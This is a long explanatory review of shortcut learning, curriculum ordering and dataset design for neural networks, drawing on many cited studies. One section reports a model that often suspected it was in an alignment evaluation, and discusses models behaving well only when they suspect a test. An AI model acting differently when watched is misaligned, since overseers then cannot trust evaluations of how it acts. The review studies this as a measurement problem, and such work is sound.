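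A second version added an irrelevant detail, such as four of the loaves being smaller than usual. Scores fell by up to 65%, often because models used the extra number in the calculation. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem is needed, so using all of them is a reliable shortcut. Changing the numbers alone would not reveal it.

These falls were measured on models from 2024, and models released in 2026 are far better at mathematics. But a high score on ordinary problems would not show whether they still use every number they are given. Models released after 2024 have failed other tests that change only irrelevant details, as GPT-5 nano did when Helff and colleagues renamed the trains.

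### Looking inside the model

All these tests use only the learner's answers. Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one property of the input, such as whether a review is favourable, from this activity. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of that activity.

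Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained one probe for the right answer and another for the shortcut, then measured how far their directions overlapped:

overlap = |*w*₁ · *w*₂| / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two probes. The result is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a network can encode a cue without using it, but the cue is likely to affect the answer if the two directions are close.

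Singh fine-tuned two models, a Llama and a Gemma with about a billion weights each, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In 99% of the training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, so the models could usually get the answer from the letter case alone. On normally written sentences, Llama's accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when it was trained without this cue. Gemma's was 60.2%, compared with 91.8%.

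The measure worked less well with other cues. When positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:", Llama's overlap was about 0.09 to 0.15, but Llama scored 30 points lower without the labels than with them. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a cue based on shared words produced about the same overlap but a gap of only 15 points. In a separate run with the speaker labels, the overlap was 0.007 and the gap was still 14 points. A model with low overlap may therefore still be relying on the cue.

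Singh also reports that penalising overlap during training improved accuracy on items without the shortcut. The improvement was exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the method worked. That would be a surprising coincidence, so the result needs replication.

Researchers can train a probe for a shortcut only if they already know what the shortcut is. BEE, a tool from bit-ml, is meant to find unknown shortcuts. It trains a simple classifier on an existing network's representations of the data. The weights for each class start at the network's representation of the class name, and BEE identifies which other concepts they move towards during training. A concept is suspicious if it does not define the class but its representation is much closer to that class's weights than to any other's. Researchers can then add the suspicious object to a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.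 BEE can detect only concepts on its list of candidates, and it shows what a simple classifier learns from the data, which may differ from what a fully fine-tuned model learns.

### Predicting which cue will win

A measure called *feature strength* predicts, before training, which of two cues a model will follow. Suppose every training text is either Spanish computer code or English prose. A classifier could learn to recognise either the language or the presence of code, and testing it on Spanish prose and English code would show which it had learned. Researchers trained and tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in this way on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, such as tone, topic and truthfulness. They linked the features in each pair in both possible ways.

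They then gave each feature a rating, like a chess player's. The difference between two ratings predicts the log-odds that the model will follow the first feature rather than the second. If Spanish had a rating of 5 and code a rating of 2, the predicted odds of the model following Spanish would be *e*³, or about 20 to 1. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from the rest, they were right 92% of the time.

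Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. A classifier trained to recognise lies may therefore learn almost any other feature that the lies in its examples share. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to look for usually helped.

The ratings are not fixed properties of the features. They were only weakly related to the ratings for probes trained on the same texts, and for some pairs, which feature won depended on which way round the researchers had linked them. Another language model wrote most of the texts, so the ratings might differ for natural writing. Feature strength only indicates what a model is likely to learn, so a developer still needs conflict items to find out what a particular model has learned.

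### Committing to an answer too early

When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can also check how its confidence in the answer changes from step to step. Confidence should rise gradually if the model is working the problem out, but it may be high from the start if the model took the answer from a hint, however careful the written steps look.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this with three planted shortcuts. The first was a statement in the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. For the second, they trained models on mathematics problems whose question number was always the answer. For the third, the verifier used in training accepted any answer divisible by 5.

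In one test, researchers interrupted a model after each step of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They measured how the model's probability was spread over the possible first tokens of the answer, not whether the answer was right. This spread is measured by entropy, which is 0 bits if all the probability is on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. Low entropy early in the reasoning means that the model has already settled on an answer.

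Zhang and colleagues labeled an answer a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it, or if the answer passed only the faulty verifier. These labels are somewhat noisy, because a model that solves a problem half the time, with or without the hint, would meet the first condition in a quarter of comparisons.

In mathematics, a randomly chosen shortcut answer showed earlier commitment than a randomly chosen honest one between 78% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of shortcut. Guessing would give 50%. For coding questions, the range was 64% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues think code was harder because its answers are longer, so the first token gives less information about the rest.

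The method worked without knowledge of the right answer, but the researchers had kept only difficult mathematics problems. A capable model given 7 + 5 will settle on 12 immediately, even without a shortcut. Early certainty therefore suggests a shortcut only if the model could not have solved the problem so soon, which becomes harder to judge as models improve. The three models had only 3 to 4 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

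### When a model recognises the test

Every test discussed so far assumes that the learner behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere, but a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an *alignment* evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

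If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it is taking a shortcut, with the test's appearance as its cue. More tests that look the same would not help, because they would all contain that cue. Only the cases in which the model does not suspect a test are informative, and there are few of them. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases but shows signs of suspicion in 960 of them. If every case counted, a true rate of bad behaviour above about 0.3% would be unlikely. If only the other 40 count, that limit rises to about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because those 40 cases may be unusual and the model may suspect a test without saying so.

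The 96% figure makes good behaviour in these tests weaker evidence about how the model will act when it thinks the situation is real. The model may still have behaved well regardless of the test, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. How much weaker the evidence is depends partly on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. The tests may be a fair guide if it suspects one just as often there, but they provide little evidence about most of what it will do if it rarely does.

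## Does the order of the material matter?

Two curricula can contain the same items and differ only in their order. Teachers usually expect order to matter, so they teach single letters before words and short words before long ones. Most neural networks are trained on items in random order. *Curriculum learning* means arranging the items deliberately, usually from easy to hard.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the idea in *Curriculum Learning*. In their definition, every item has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how often it comes up. Easy items start with higher weights, no weight may fall, and the variety of the material must keep growing. By the end, every weight is 1 and the learner is training on the full material. Easy items therefore stay in the training material throughout, but their share shrinks as harder ones are added.

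Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons why starting with easy items might help. Items that a learner isn't ready for can waste its time or mislead it. Starting with easy items might also lead it to a better final solution. Training resembles walking downhill in a landscape where height stands for error, and the walker can get stuck in a shallow valley. A method called continuation starts with a smoothed landscape that has few shallow valleys, then gradually restores the detail. If easy items produce a smoother landscape, the network may already be in a deep valley when the shallow ones appear.

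In one experiment, a network had to sort drawings into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 passes through the data on an easy set, containing only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, before switching to a harder set. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra drawings alone don't explain the gain.

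They also trained a small language model to rank possible next words. Its first pass used only text made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added 5,000 more, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the right word's rank was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without the curriculum. The improvement was reliable but small. If the logarithms are natural, the typical rank fell from about 17 to about 16.

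### Thousands of orderings

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, searched much more widely. They scored the difficulty of each photograph in two standard collections by how consistently networks trained without it classified it correctly. They then tried 180 schedules for adding photographs to the training set, running each one with the easiest first, with the hardest first and in random order.

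The best of 180 schedules is likely to look good by luck alone. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as one of their baselines. No order gave a statistically significant improvement. Adding photographs in random order worked as well as adding the easiest first, so any slight benefit came from the growing training set. Networks also tended to learn the same photographs first even when they saw them all in random order, so a curriculum may add little.

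Easy-first order clearly helped in short training runs of 1,760 and 352 steps (the standard runs had 35,200). It also helped when some labels were wrong. Starting with the hardest photographs did not help in either case.

Order can have much larger effects in special cases. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with remainders after division by 9,973, using only 0.3% of the possible problems. A network that saw them in a new random order on every pass got 0.30% of test problems right after 5,000 passes. Two networks that each saw the same problems in its own fixed order reached 99.5%, after 487 and 659 passes. One of the fixed orders was random, so the benefit did not come from putting easy problems first. Another structured order prevented learning altogether. This is a single, very regular task, and the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

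### Why animals benefit when networks often don't

Animal trainers rely heavily on teaching easy material first. Mice learning one standard laboratory task go through six stages of increasing difficulty, and people learn to tell visual categories apart faster when the first examples exaggerate the difference. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) tried to explain why neural networks often don't benefit from this ordering.

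In the model, a "teacher" network labels each item using half of the item's features, and a "student" network has to learn the same rule. The other features are random noise. In hard items the noise varies a lot, and in the easiest items it is zero. A weight changes in proportion to its input, so the easy items build up the student's weights on the relevant features without teaching it to use the noise.

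The student's accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(*r* / √(1 + *kΔ*))

where *r* is how closely its weights on the relevant features match the teacher's, from 0 to 1, *k* is the squared size of its weights on the noise relative to those on the relevant features, and *Δ* is the variance of the noise. If *r* and *k* are both 1, the student gets 100% on items without noise and 75% on items where *Δ* is 1. A perfect score on the easy items can therefore hide a reliance on features that the student should ignore.

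When the student saw each item only once, easy-first order made it learn faster but hardly changed its final accuracy. The benefit disappeared if most of the features were relevant. Saglietti and colleagues point out that people also get no benefit from a curriculum when nothing irrelevant varies.

When the student instead trained on each stage's items until its error stopped falling, order made no difference. This simple network has only one best solution for the last set of items and reaches it from any starting point. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the results of Wu and colleagues, although deep networks can have many solutions. The benefit returned when they penalised the student for moving away from the weights it had learned in the easy stage. An easy-first curriculum may therefore help only if the learner retains what it learned early on.

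### Pretraining and the timing of good data

Language models usually go through most of their pretraining text a few times at most, so according to the theory, order is more likely to matter for them. The evidence is mixed. Chobey, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data*, used about 10 million words and word fragments, many of them from transcribed speech and children's stories. They ordered the sentences by how unpredictable each was to other small models. A model trained only on this curriculum did worse than one trained for as long in random order. When a few passes in random order followed the curriculum, the model did slightly better on grammar than a model trained in random order throughout.

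Some of the gain from a curriculum can come from leaving out bad material. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this by training new models on a shuffled version of the text that three curriculum-trained models had seen before reaching their best scores. The new models did better than models trained on everything in random order, but worse than models that saw the same selected text from easy to hard. Both the selection and the order therefore helped in these three cases.

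The measure of difficulty also matters. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered items by estimates of how much each one influences the model. The best of these curricula beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another, whereas recent curricula designed by hand had shown little benefit. The paper suggests that the gains have more to do with how networks train than with any resemblance to a child's development. Such gains may be smaller in larger models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models went through the same phases of learning whatever the order, and differences in training stability were smaller in larger models.

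Large developers routinely save mathematics, code and other carefully selected text for the last part of pretraining. They also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the model is changing least when it reaches this text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examined this conflict in more than 250 training runs. When the learning rate fell steadily, introducing a fixed amount of mathematical text earlier, mixed with ordinary web text, led to better predictions of mathematical text than saving it for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

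*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in benchmark scores. Adding more selected text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, and slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes placing the best text at the point in training whose data the finished model would predict most accurately, which can be well before the end. The timing of good material matters in pretraining, but none of these findings depends on putting easy material first.

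### Fine-tuning and scarce rewards

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on easy problems first was not consistently better than using random order. Neither were hard-first or mixed schedules. They trained models with up to 9 billion weights on arithmetic and logic problems, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then tested them on harder problems of the same kinds. For example, a small Llama model solved 3% of arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps before fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27% with random order and 28% with easy-first order.

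The best order may depend on the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on three kinds of problem. Their mixed schedule went from easy to hard, but drew half the items at each stage at random from all levels. The last column shows their own schedule, which adjusts the mixture during training:

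| Task | Easy first | Mixed | Random | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

Ding and Ye explain these differences by *relative transfer*, which compares how much a training step on hard items reduces the error on easy items with how much a step on easy items does. A value of 1 means both help equally, and a negative value means practice on hard items makes the model worse at easy ones. Transfer from hard to easy was strong in Sudoku, so a model could finish training on hard puzzles without losing its ability to solve easy ones. Transfer was weak in the other two tasks, so models needed to keep practising the easier levels.

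The case for starting with easy items is stronger when rewards are rare. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) notes that very hard problems give RLVR almost no signal to learn from. Suppose the training algorithm compares eight answers to each problem, as in the Python experiments. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will have at least one success in 0.8% of these groups, compared with 94% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time.

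Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed curriculum learning in a simple model where a learner has to hit a target. With *dense* rewards, every attempt shows how far off it was. With *sparse* rewards, only attempts near the target earn a noticeable reward. Suppose the target is effectively one unit wide, and learning is complete once the average attempt is within 0.1 units of the centre. In the simplest version of their model, learning from a starting point six units away takes about 20% longer than from three units away with dense rewards, but more than 100,000 times as long with sparse ones.

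If effort is penalized, a learner with sparse rewards may also settle on doing nothing. Vastola and colleagues found that useful curricula made rewards more frequent and steered the learner away from such poor solutions. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives conditions under which a curriculum exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. For example, if a task needs a million samples when learned directly, but splits into three stages that each need only the cube root of that number, or 100, the stages together need 300.

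This may explain why Mordig and colleagues found so little. On one of their two sets of arithmetic problems, the small Llama model could already solve between 39% and 95% of the problems at each level used in training. On the other set, it solved only 4% to 10% of the problems at the four hardest training levels but 59% of the easier ones. Random order kept including those easier problems, so the model could earn rewards from the start. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that easy problems were important at first but that the model overfitted unless the schedule phased them out.

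### What if the easy items carry the cue?

In the model that Saglietti and colleagues studied, leaving out a distraction makes an item easy. The first pages of a predictable book are easy because a picture gives away the answer, so a child who starts with them gets practice in using the picture.

Developers who measure difficulty automatically can make the same mistake. In the film-review example, a network that learns punctuation first, like the networks that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, soon has a low error on the 950 reviews where punctuation agrees with the label and a high error on the other 50. If developers score difficulty by this error and begin with the easiest 800 reviews, the first stage will contain no conflict items. Cue reliability will rise from 95% to 100% just when the network is starting to learn. Wrongly labelled items also get high scores, so the score cannot distinguish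 them from items that would have taught the skill. Postponing the wrongly labelled items may be why easy-first order helps with noisy data.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested directly how a cue's reliability early in training affects what a network learns. They gave each image an object, which was the right answer, and a texture that could also indicate the answer. Cue reliability *p* was the share of training images on which the two matched. They also expressed it as *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the texture tells a learner about the label. With *K* classes, this is

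log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1))

in bits, assuming that every wrong texture is equally likely. With ten classes, a texture that matches at the chance rate of 10% provides no information. One that matches half the time provides 0.74 bits, and one that always matches provides 3.32 bits, enough to identify the class.

In the first experiment, networks named one of four shapes, each filled with one of four textures. After ordinary training, in which texture was a highly reliable clue to shape, a small image network scored 89.4% on a matched test and 5.6% on a conflict test, where guessing would give 25%. It chose the answer that fitted the texture on 87.9% of the conflict items. When training began with randomly assigned textures, the same kind of network scored 87.7% on the matched test and 81.2% on the conflict test. Starting with random textures therefore lowered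 matched accuracy by less than two points and raised conflict accuracy by about 76 points.

The problem also appeared in a network with a different design, a small vision transformer, which scored 3.8% on conflict items after ordinary training. Starting with a mixture of images that emphasised structure raised its score to 64.3%.

Park and colleagues also found that degrading the images did not solve the problem while the texture remained predictive. In a closer test, they added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object, then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of several existing image networks, which they left unchanged. Average accuracy on conflict items rose as the texture became less reliable, from 11.4% when it always matched the object to 44.9% when it matched 75% of the time and 56.9% when it matched at the chance rate. Degrading the images when the texture always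 matched lowered accuracy further, to 5.6%.

### How long does the protection last?

Park and colleagues then trained whole networks on the photographs, starting with different levels of texture reliability. Afterwards they fine-tuned every network on images in which the texture was highly predictive. The table shows accuracy on conflict items, averaged over two kinds of network:

| Texture reliability in early training | Before fine-tuning | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
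|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100%, degraded images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single pass through cue-rich material removed most of the benefit of the better start. By the end, all the networks chose the answer that matched the texture on every conflict item. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the cue unreliable throughout later training because early protection does not last.

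The protection lasted better in an experiment with handwritten digits. After one pass of biased fine-tuning, a small network that began with a texture reliability of 25% got 63.3% of conflict items right, compared with 3.2% for one that began at 100%. The corresponding scores for another type of network were 95.4% and 48.0%.

Cue competition suggests why the tasks might differ. In the example with the dog pages, suppose a child has already learned from plain pages and then sees only illustrated ones. If the letters' weight has reached 0.9, little error remains, and the picture gains a weight of only 0.08. If the letters' weight has reached only 0.3, the picture gains 0.56 and the letters finish at 0.44, so the child follows the picture whenever the two disagree. The networks trained on photographs were far from mastering the objects when the reliable texture returned, so there was still plenty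 of error for the texture to reduce. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, predictable books should do less harm to a child who can already decode well than to one who has just started.

### Choosing words for a network that learns to read

In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) studied whether the order of the material matters in learning to read. Their network receives the letters of a one-syllable word and must produce its speech sounds. Psychologists have long used networks of this kind to model how children learn to read. One of the researchers, Seidenberg, wants schools to teach fewer phonics rules.

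The network had 10,000 learning trials, about as many words as a child would meet in 80 early reading books. That is too few to master English spelling, so the choice of words matters. The researchers collected 2,869 words suitable for children, trained the network on either 200 or 1,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. They repeated the experiment with a vocabulary based on texts for adults.

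An algorithm set the probability of choosing each word at the start and end of training, with a gradual shift in between. It adjusted these probabilities step by step to improve the network's accuracy on untaught words. The network read untaught words more accurately after training on the resulting sequences than after training on random sequences or sequences that favoured common words. The differences were statistically reliable in every condition and larger when the network could train on only 200 words, although its accuracy was higher with 1,000.

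The algorithm's choices are hard to describe. Sen and colleagues compared the chosen words on 12 properties, including length, frequency and how predictable their spellings were, and no correlation was stronger than 0.23. With 200 words from the children's vocabulary, the algorithm slightly favoured words whose endings had predictable pronunciations. With 200 from the adult vocabulary, it slightly favoured longer words and words with less predictable vowels. With 1,000 words, almost no pattern remained. A teacher could not turn these results into a rule such as "short, regular words first".

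Order may have contributed little, because the probabilities at the start and end of training were not very different. The changing schedule beat the best fixed set of probabilities, but the researchers found the schedule by continuing the search from that fixed set, so some of the improvement could have come from searching longer. The algorithm also chose its sequences using the same untaught words that the researchers used to report the results, so those results are probably too favorable.

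The experiment therefore supports choosing words carefully more than teaching them in any particular order. That is mildly encouraging for Seidenberg's untested plan to teach 100 selected words and let children infer the rest. The result can't help a school choose between decodable and predictable books, because the network was given only letters, with no pictures or repeated sentences to rely on.

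### Is simple text easier to learn from?

Ordering text from easy to hard assumes that text that is easy to read is also easy to learn from. The TinyStories collection seemed to support this. It consists of short stories that larger language models wrote in the language of young children, and very small models trained on it can write surprisingly coherent stories.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested whether the simple language was responsible. They had a Llama model write two new collections from nearly identical instructions, one with words for children and the other with vocabulary for college-educated adults. The first scored at about a second-grade reading level on a standard formula, and the second scored between ninth and tenth grade. They trained models of 262,000 to 33 million weights on each collection, and another language model scored the trained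 models' stories out of 100 for coherence.

Models trained on the adult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on the children's stories, and they reached that level sooner, scoring above 85 after one pass through the data. Some of the difference in speed may have come from the adult stories themselves, which the judge rated 94.4 for coherence, compared with 89.5 for the children's stories. Even so, there was no sign that simpler language sped up learning.

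Repetition was a better predictor. Both collections contained far fewer different word sequences than ordinary web text. Models trained on web text about as hard to read as the adult stories captured much less of that text's coherence. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that TinyStories also often repeats the same phrases. A small model can do well on such text by learning its recurring patterns, much as a child can get through a predictable book by learning its sentence frame. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's largest model continued the adult stories about as coherently as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but their small models did much worse on openings from other kinds of text.

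## How can the material be built so that the shortcut stops paying?

The remedy depends on what the designer knows. If she has identified the cue, she can change the material so the cue no longer predicts the answer. If she can sort the items into groups, she can make errors in the neglected groups count for more. If she can do neither, she has to vary the material broadly or find a remedy that doesn't require knowing the cue.

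### When the designer knows the cue

In the film-review example, the designer could delete 900 of the 950 reviews in which punctuation agrees with the label, but that would leave only 100 to train on. She could add 900 reviews in which punctuation and content disagree, but someone would have to write them. She could strip the last character from every review, but then the model would not be trained on punctuation that appears in real use. The easiest method is to toss a coin for each review to decide whether it ends with an exclamation mark or a full stop. This keeps all 1,000 reviews and reduces cue reliability to about 50%.

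The coin toss is possible only because changing the punctuation doesn't change the right answer. Lin and colleagues used the same freedom when they gave the Sokoban moves new names in every prompt. People who write synthetic problems have even more freedom because they control every word.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used this freedom to build logic problems for reinforcement learning. Each problem lists some facts and rules, such as "Nick is trelo" and "If Nick is trelo, then Nick is quabe", and offers four conclusions, only one of which follows. To make a problem, their program builds a complete proof for each of the four conclusions and then breaks three of the proofs by changing one statement in each. These are the steps that remove possible cues:

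| Step | Cue it removes |
|---|---|
| Invent a new five-letter word for every property | Real-world knowledge, and any word that tends to go with right answers |
| Reassign the people's names in every problem | Any name that tends to go with right answers |
| Choose the statement to break at random from the whole proof | A fixed place where wrong proofs fail |
| Reverse properties at random wherever the logic allows "not" | The number of negations |
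| Shuffle the facts and the four conclusions | Position on the page |

Choosing the broken statement at random makes one shortcut much less useful. Suppose each proof is a chain of one starting fact and eight rules, and the program always deletes the last rule. None of the wrong conclusions would then appear at the end of a rule, so a model could score 100% by picking the only conclusion that does. If the program is equally likely to delete any of the nine statements, a model using this shortcut would score only about 28%, compared with 25% for guessing. It could do better by checking further back along each chain, but that is the reasoning the problems are meant to teach. The program also adds as many as five irrelevant rules, some of which can end in a wrong conclusion, making the shortcut even less useful.

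Wang and colleagues made five versions of the problems, from simple "if-then" rules to a logic with "and", "not", "or" and "for all". They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on each version and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Its average score was 49.4% before training, levelled off at around 52% with the two simplest versions, and reached 60.1% with the richest. The program randomised names, words and order in every version, so removing these cues cannot by itself explain the larger gain, and good material also needs content worth learning.

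Even then, a model may learn a narrower skill than the designer intended. The models trained on the longest proofs in the richest version could solve somewhat longer ones, but their accuracy was close to chance on proofs about three times as long as any in training.

### Robots that follow the camera

Camera images are harder for a designer to rewrite than sentences. Gerigk and colleagues, whose robot models learned two tasks from two different viewpoints, left the images alone and changed the training procedure. Their method, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that predicts from the model's visual features which task the robot is doing. The classifier is trained as usual, but the training algorithm reverses its gradient before passing it to the visual part of the model, so that part changes in ways that make the classifier fail. As a result, the visual evidence about the task keeps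 shifting during training, while the written instruction stays reliable.

Without scrubbing, a model called π0 never did the right task when the instruction and the viewpoint belonged to different tasks, and it took the shortcut 99% of the time. With scrubbing, it succeeded 48% of the time and never took the shortcut, and its success on the original pairings hardly changed. On a physical robot, the background and the colour of a cup both indicated the task during training. In tests where these cues pointed to the wrong task, one small model's success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

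The results were less reliable with a newer model, π0.5. Scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to scrub each model partly by its success on mismatched pairings, and a developer without such a conflict test would have no good way to set the strength. All the experiments involved only two tasks.

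"Scrubbing" is a slightly misleading name, because the models kept the information but relied on it less. Simple probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Directly pushing the models' attention away from the image was less effective, and π0 still took the shortcut 68% of the time with that method.

### When the items can be sorted into groups

Sometimes the designer can label a cue but cannot edit it. In a collection of chest X-rays, for example, she may know which patients already have a chest drain, a sign of treatment that a network can mistake for a sign of disease. She can then form groups from each combination of label and cue, and train for the group with the highest error. If *θ* stands for the network's weights and *L_g*(*θ*) for its average error on group *g*, the aim is to find

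min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L_g*(*θ*) ]

Suppose one rule classifies the film reviews by punctuation alone, while another classifies them by content and is right 90% of the time in every group. The punctuation rule is wrong on 5% of reviews overall, compared with 10% for the content rule, so ordinary training favours the punctuation rule. But worst-group training favours the content rule, because the punctuation rule is wrong on every review in its worst group and the content rule is wrong on only 10% in any group.

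Sagawa and colleagues introduced this objective for neural networks in 2019 as group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO. The algorithm gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest error. They found that it could fail in large networks, which memorised the small groups, unless they also used strong regularisation or early stopping. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method by Evan Liu and colleagues, does not need group labels in the training set. It trains a network once, then trains again with more weight on the items the first network got wrong. In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues showed that retraining only the last layer of a trained network on a small set with balanced groups could be enough. This works if the network has learned features for the skill but gives them too little influence.

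A more recent comparison was much less favourable to reweighting. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial marks to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The mark was faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square that moved from image to image. They then compared how many diseased images a network detected with the mark and without it. The table shows this difference in percentage points when the mark and the diagnosis agreed in 95% of training images:

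| Training method | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, moving square | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 91 | 79 | 70 |
| GroupDRO | 99 | 98 | 70 | 48 |
| Just Train Twice | 98 | 95 | 67 | 51 |
| Pasting in patches of other images | 98 | 33 | 14 | 13 |
| Guidance from a clean sample | 37 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary, on unmarked images | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

GroupDRO and Just Train Twice helped somewhat with the moving square but not with the other marks on X-rays, possibly because few images broke the pattern. Only about 73 of the 1,457 diseased X-rays in the training set (5%) did, and a network could memorise that many. Boland and colleagues used the settings the methods' inventors recommended and did not tune them for these images, so better results may be possible.

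Their experiments also suggest when retraining the last layer might work. They trained networks on X-rays in which the mark always accompanied disease, then tested them on unmarked X-rays. They measured how often a diseased image received a higher score than a healthy one, for which guessing gives 50%. After training with the moving square, the figure was 70%, not far below the 75% of a network that had never seen a mark. The network trained with the square had evidently learned features of the disease, which a new last layer could use. After training with noise, the figure was 49%, so that network may have learned no such features for a new last layer to use.

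### A small clean sample

The method that did best in that table needs a sample of images that someone has checked for cues. Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a clean fifth of the data and a "student" on the marked remainder. They attached simple classifiers to the inner layers of both networks. The student had to learn the diagnoses and also match the predictions of the teacher's classifiers.

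They guided the inner layers because the shortcuts showed up there. A network that relied on noise became unusually confident in its earliest layers, while one that relied on a square became unusually confident only in later layers. When the student matched only the teacher's final answers, the difference between X-rays with and without noise was 83 points. Guidance at all 17 inner layers reduced it to 27. A teacher trained on just 56 skin images still reduced the student's reliance on the marks considerably.

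In practice, even a checked sample may contain some cues. Boland and colleagues therefore put the mark on 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's diseased X-rays and on none of the healthy ones. With the moving square, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even at 15%. With noise or the fixed square, it did noticeably worse at 5%. If the teacher had a fifth of the X-rays, 5% was only about 15 marked images.

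This result shows how little contamination can weaken the protection. It does not show that 15 images can create a shortcut in otherwise clean material, because the student's own data had the mark at a level of 85% throughout. The marks that did harm at low levels were the visually simpler ones, which fits what Hermann and colleagues found about availability. Boland and colleagues advise people who check data to remove the most obvious cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

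### When nobody knows the cue

A designer who cannot name the cue can still try to vary everything that should not affect the answer. The table of medical results shows that this works for some cues but not others. Pasting patches of one image into another often covers up a small square, but it leaves noise spread over the whole image in place, and it did not reduce reliance on that noise.

More data does not necessarily add useful variation. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Apparently the models used the look of the scene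 to identify a dataset, then did what robots in that dataset do.

Xing and colleagues calculated how closely instructions and viewpoints are linked in two equally large datasets that share neither. Within each dataset, the two vary independently. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (each determines the other), the link is

4 / (*C* + 4)

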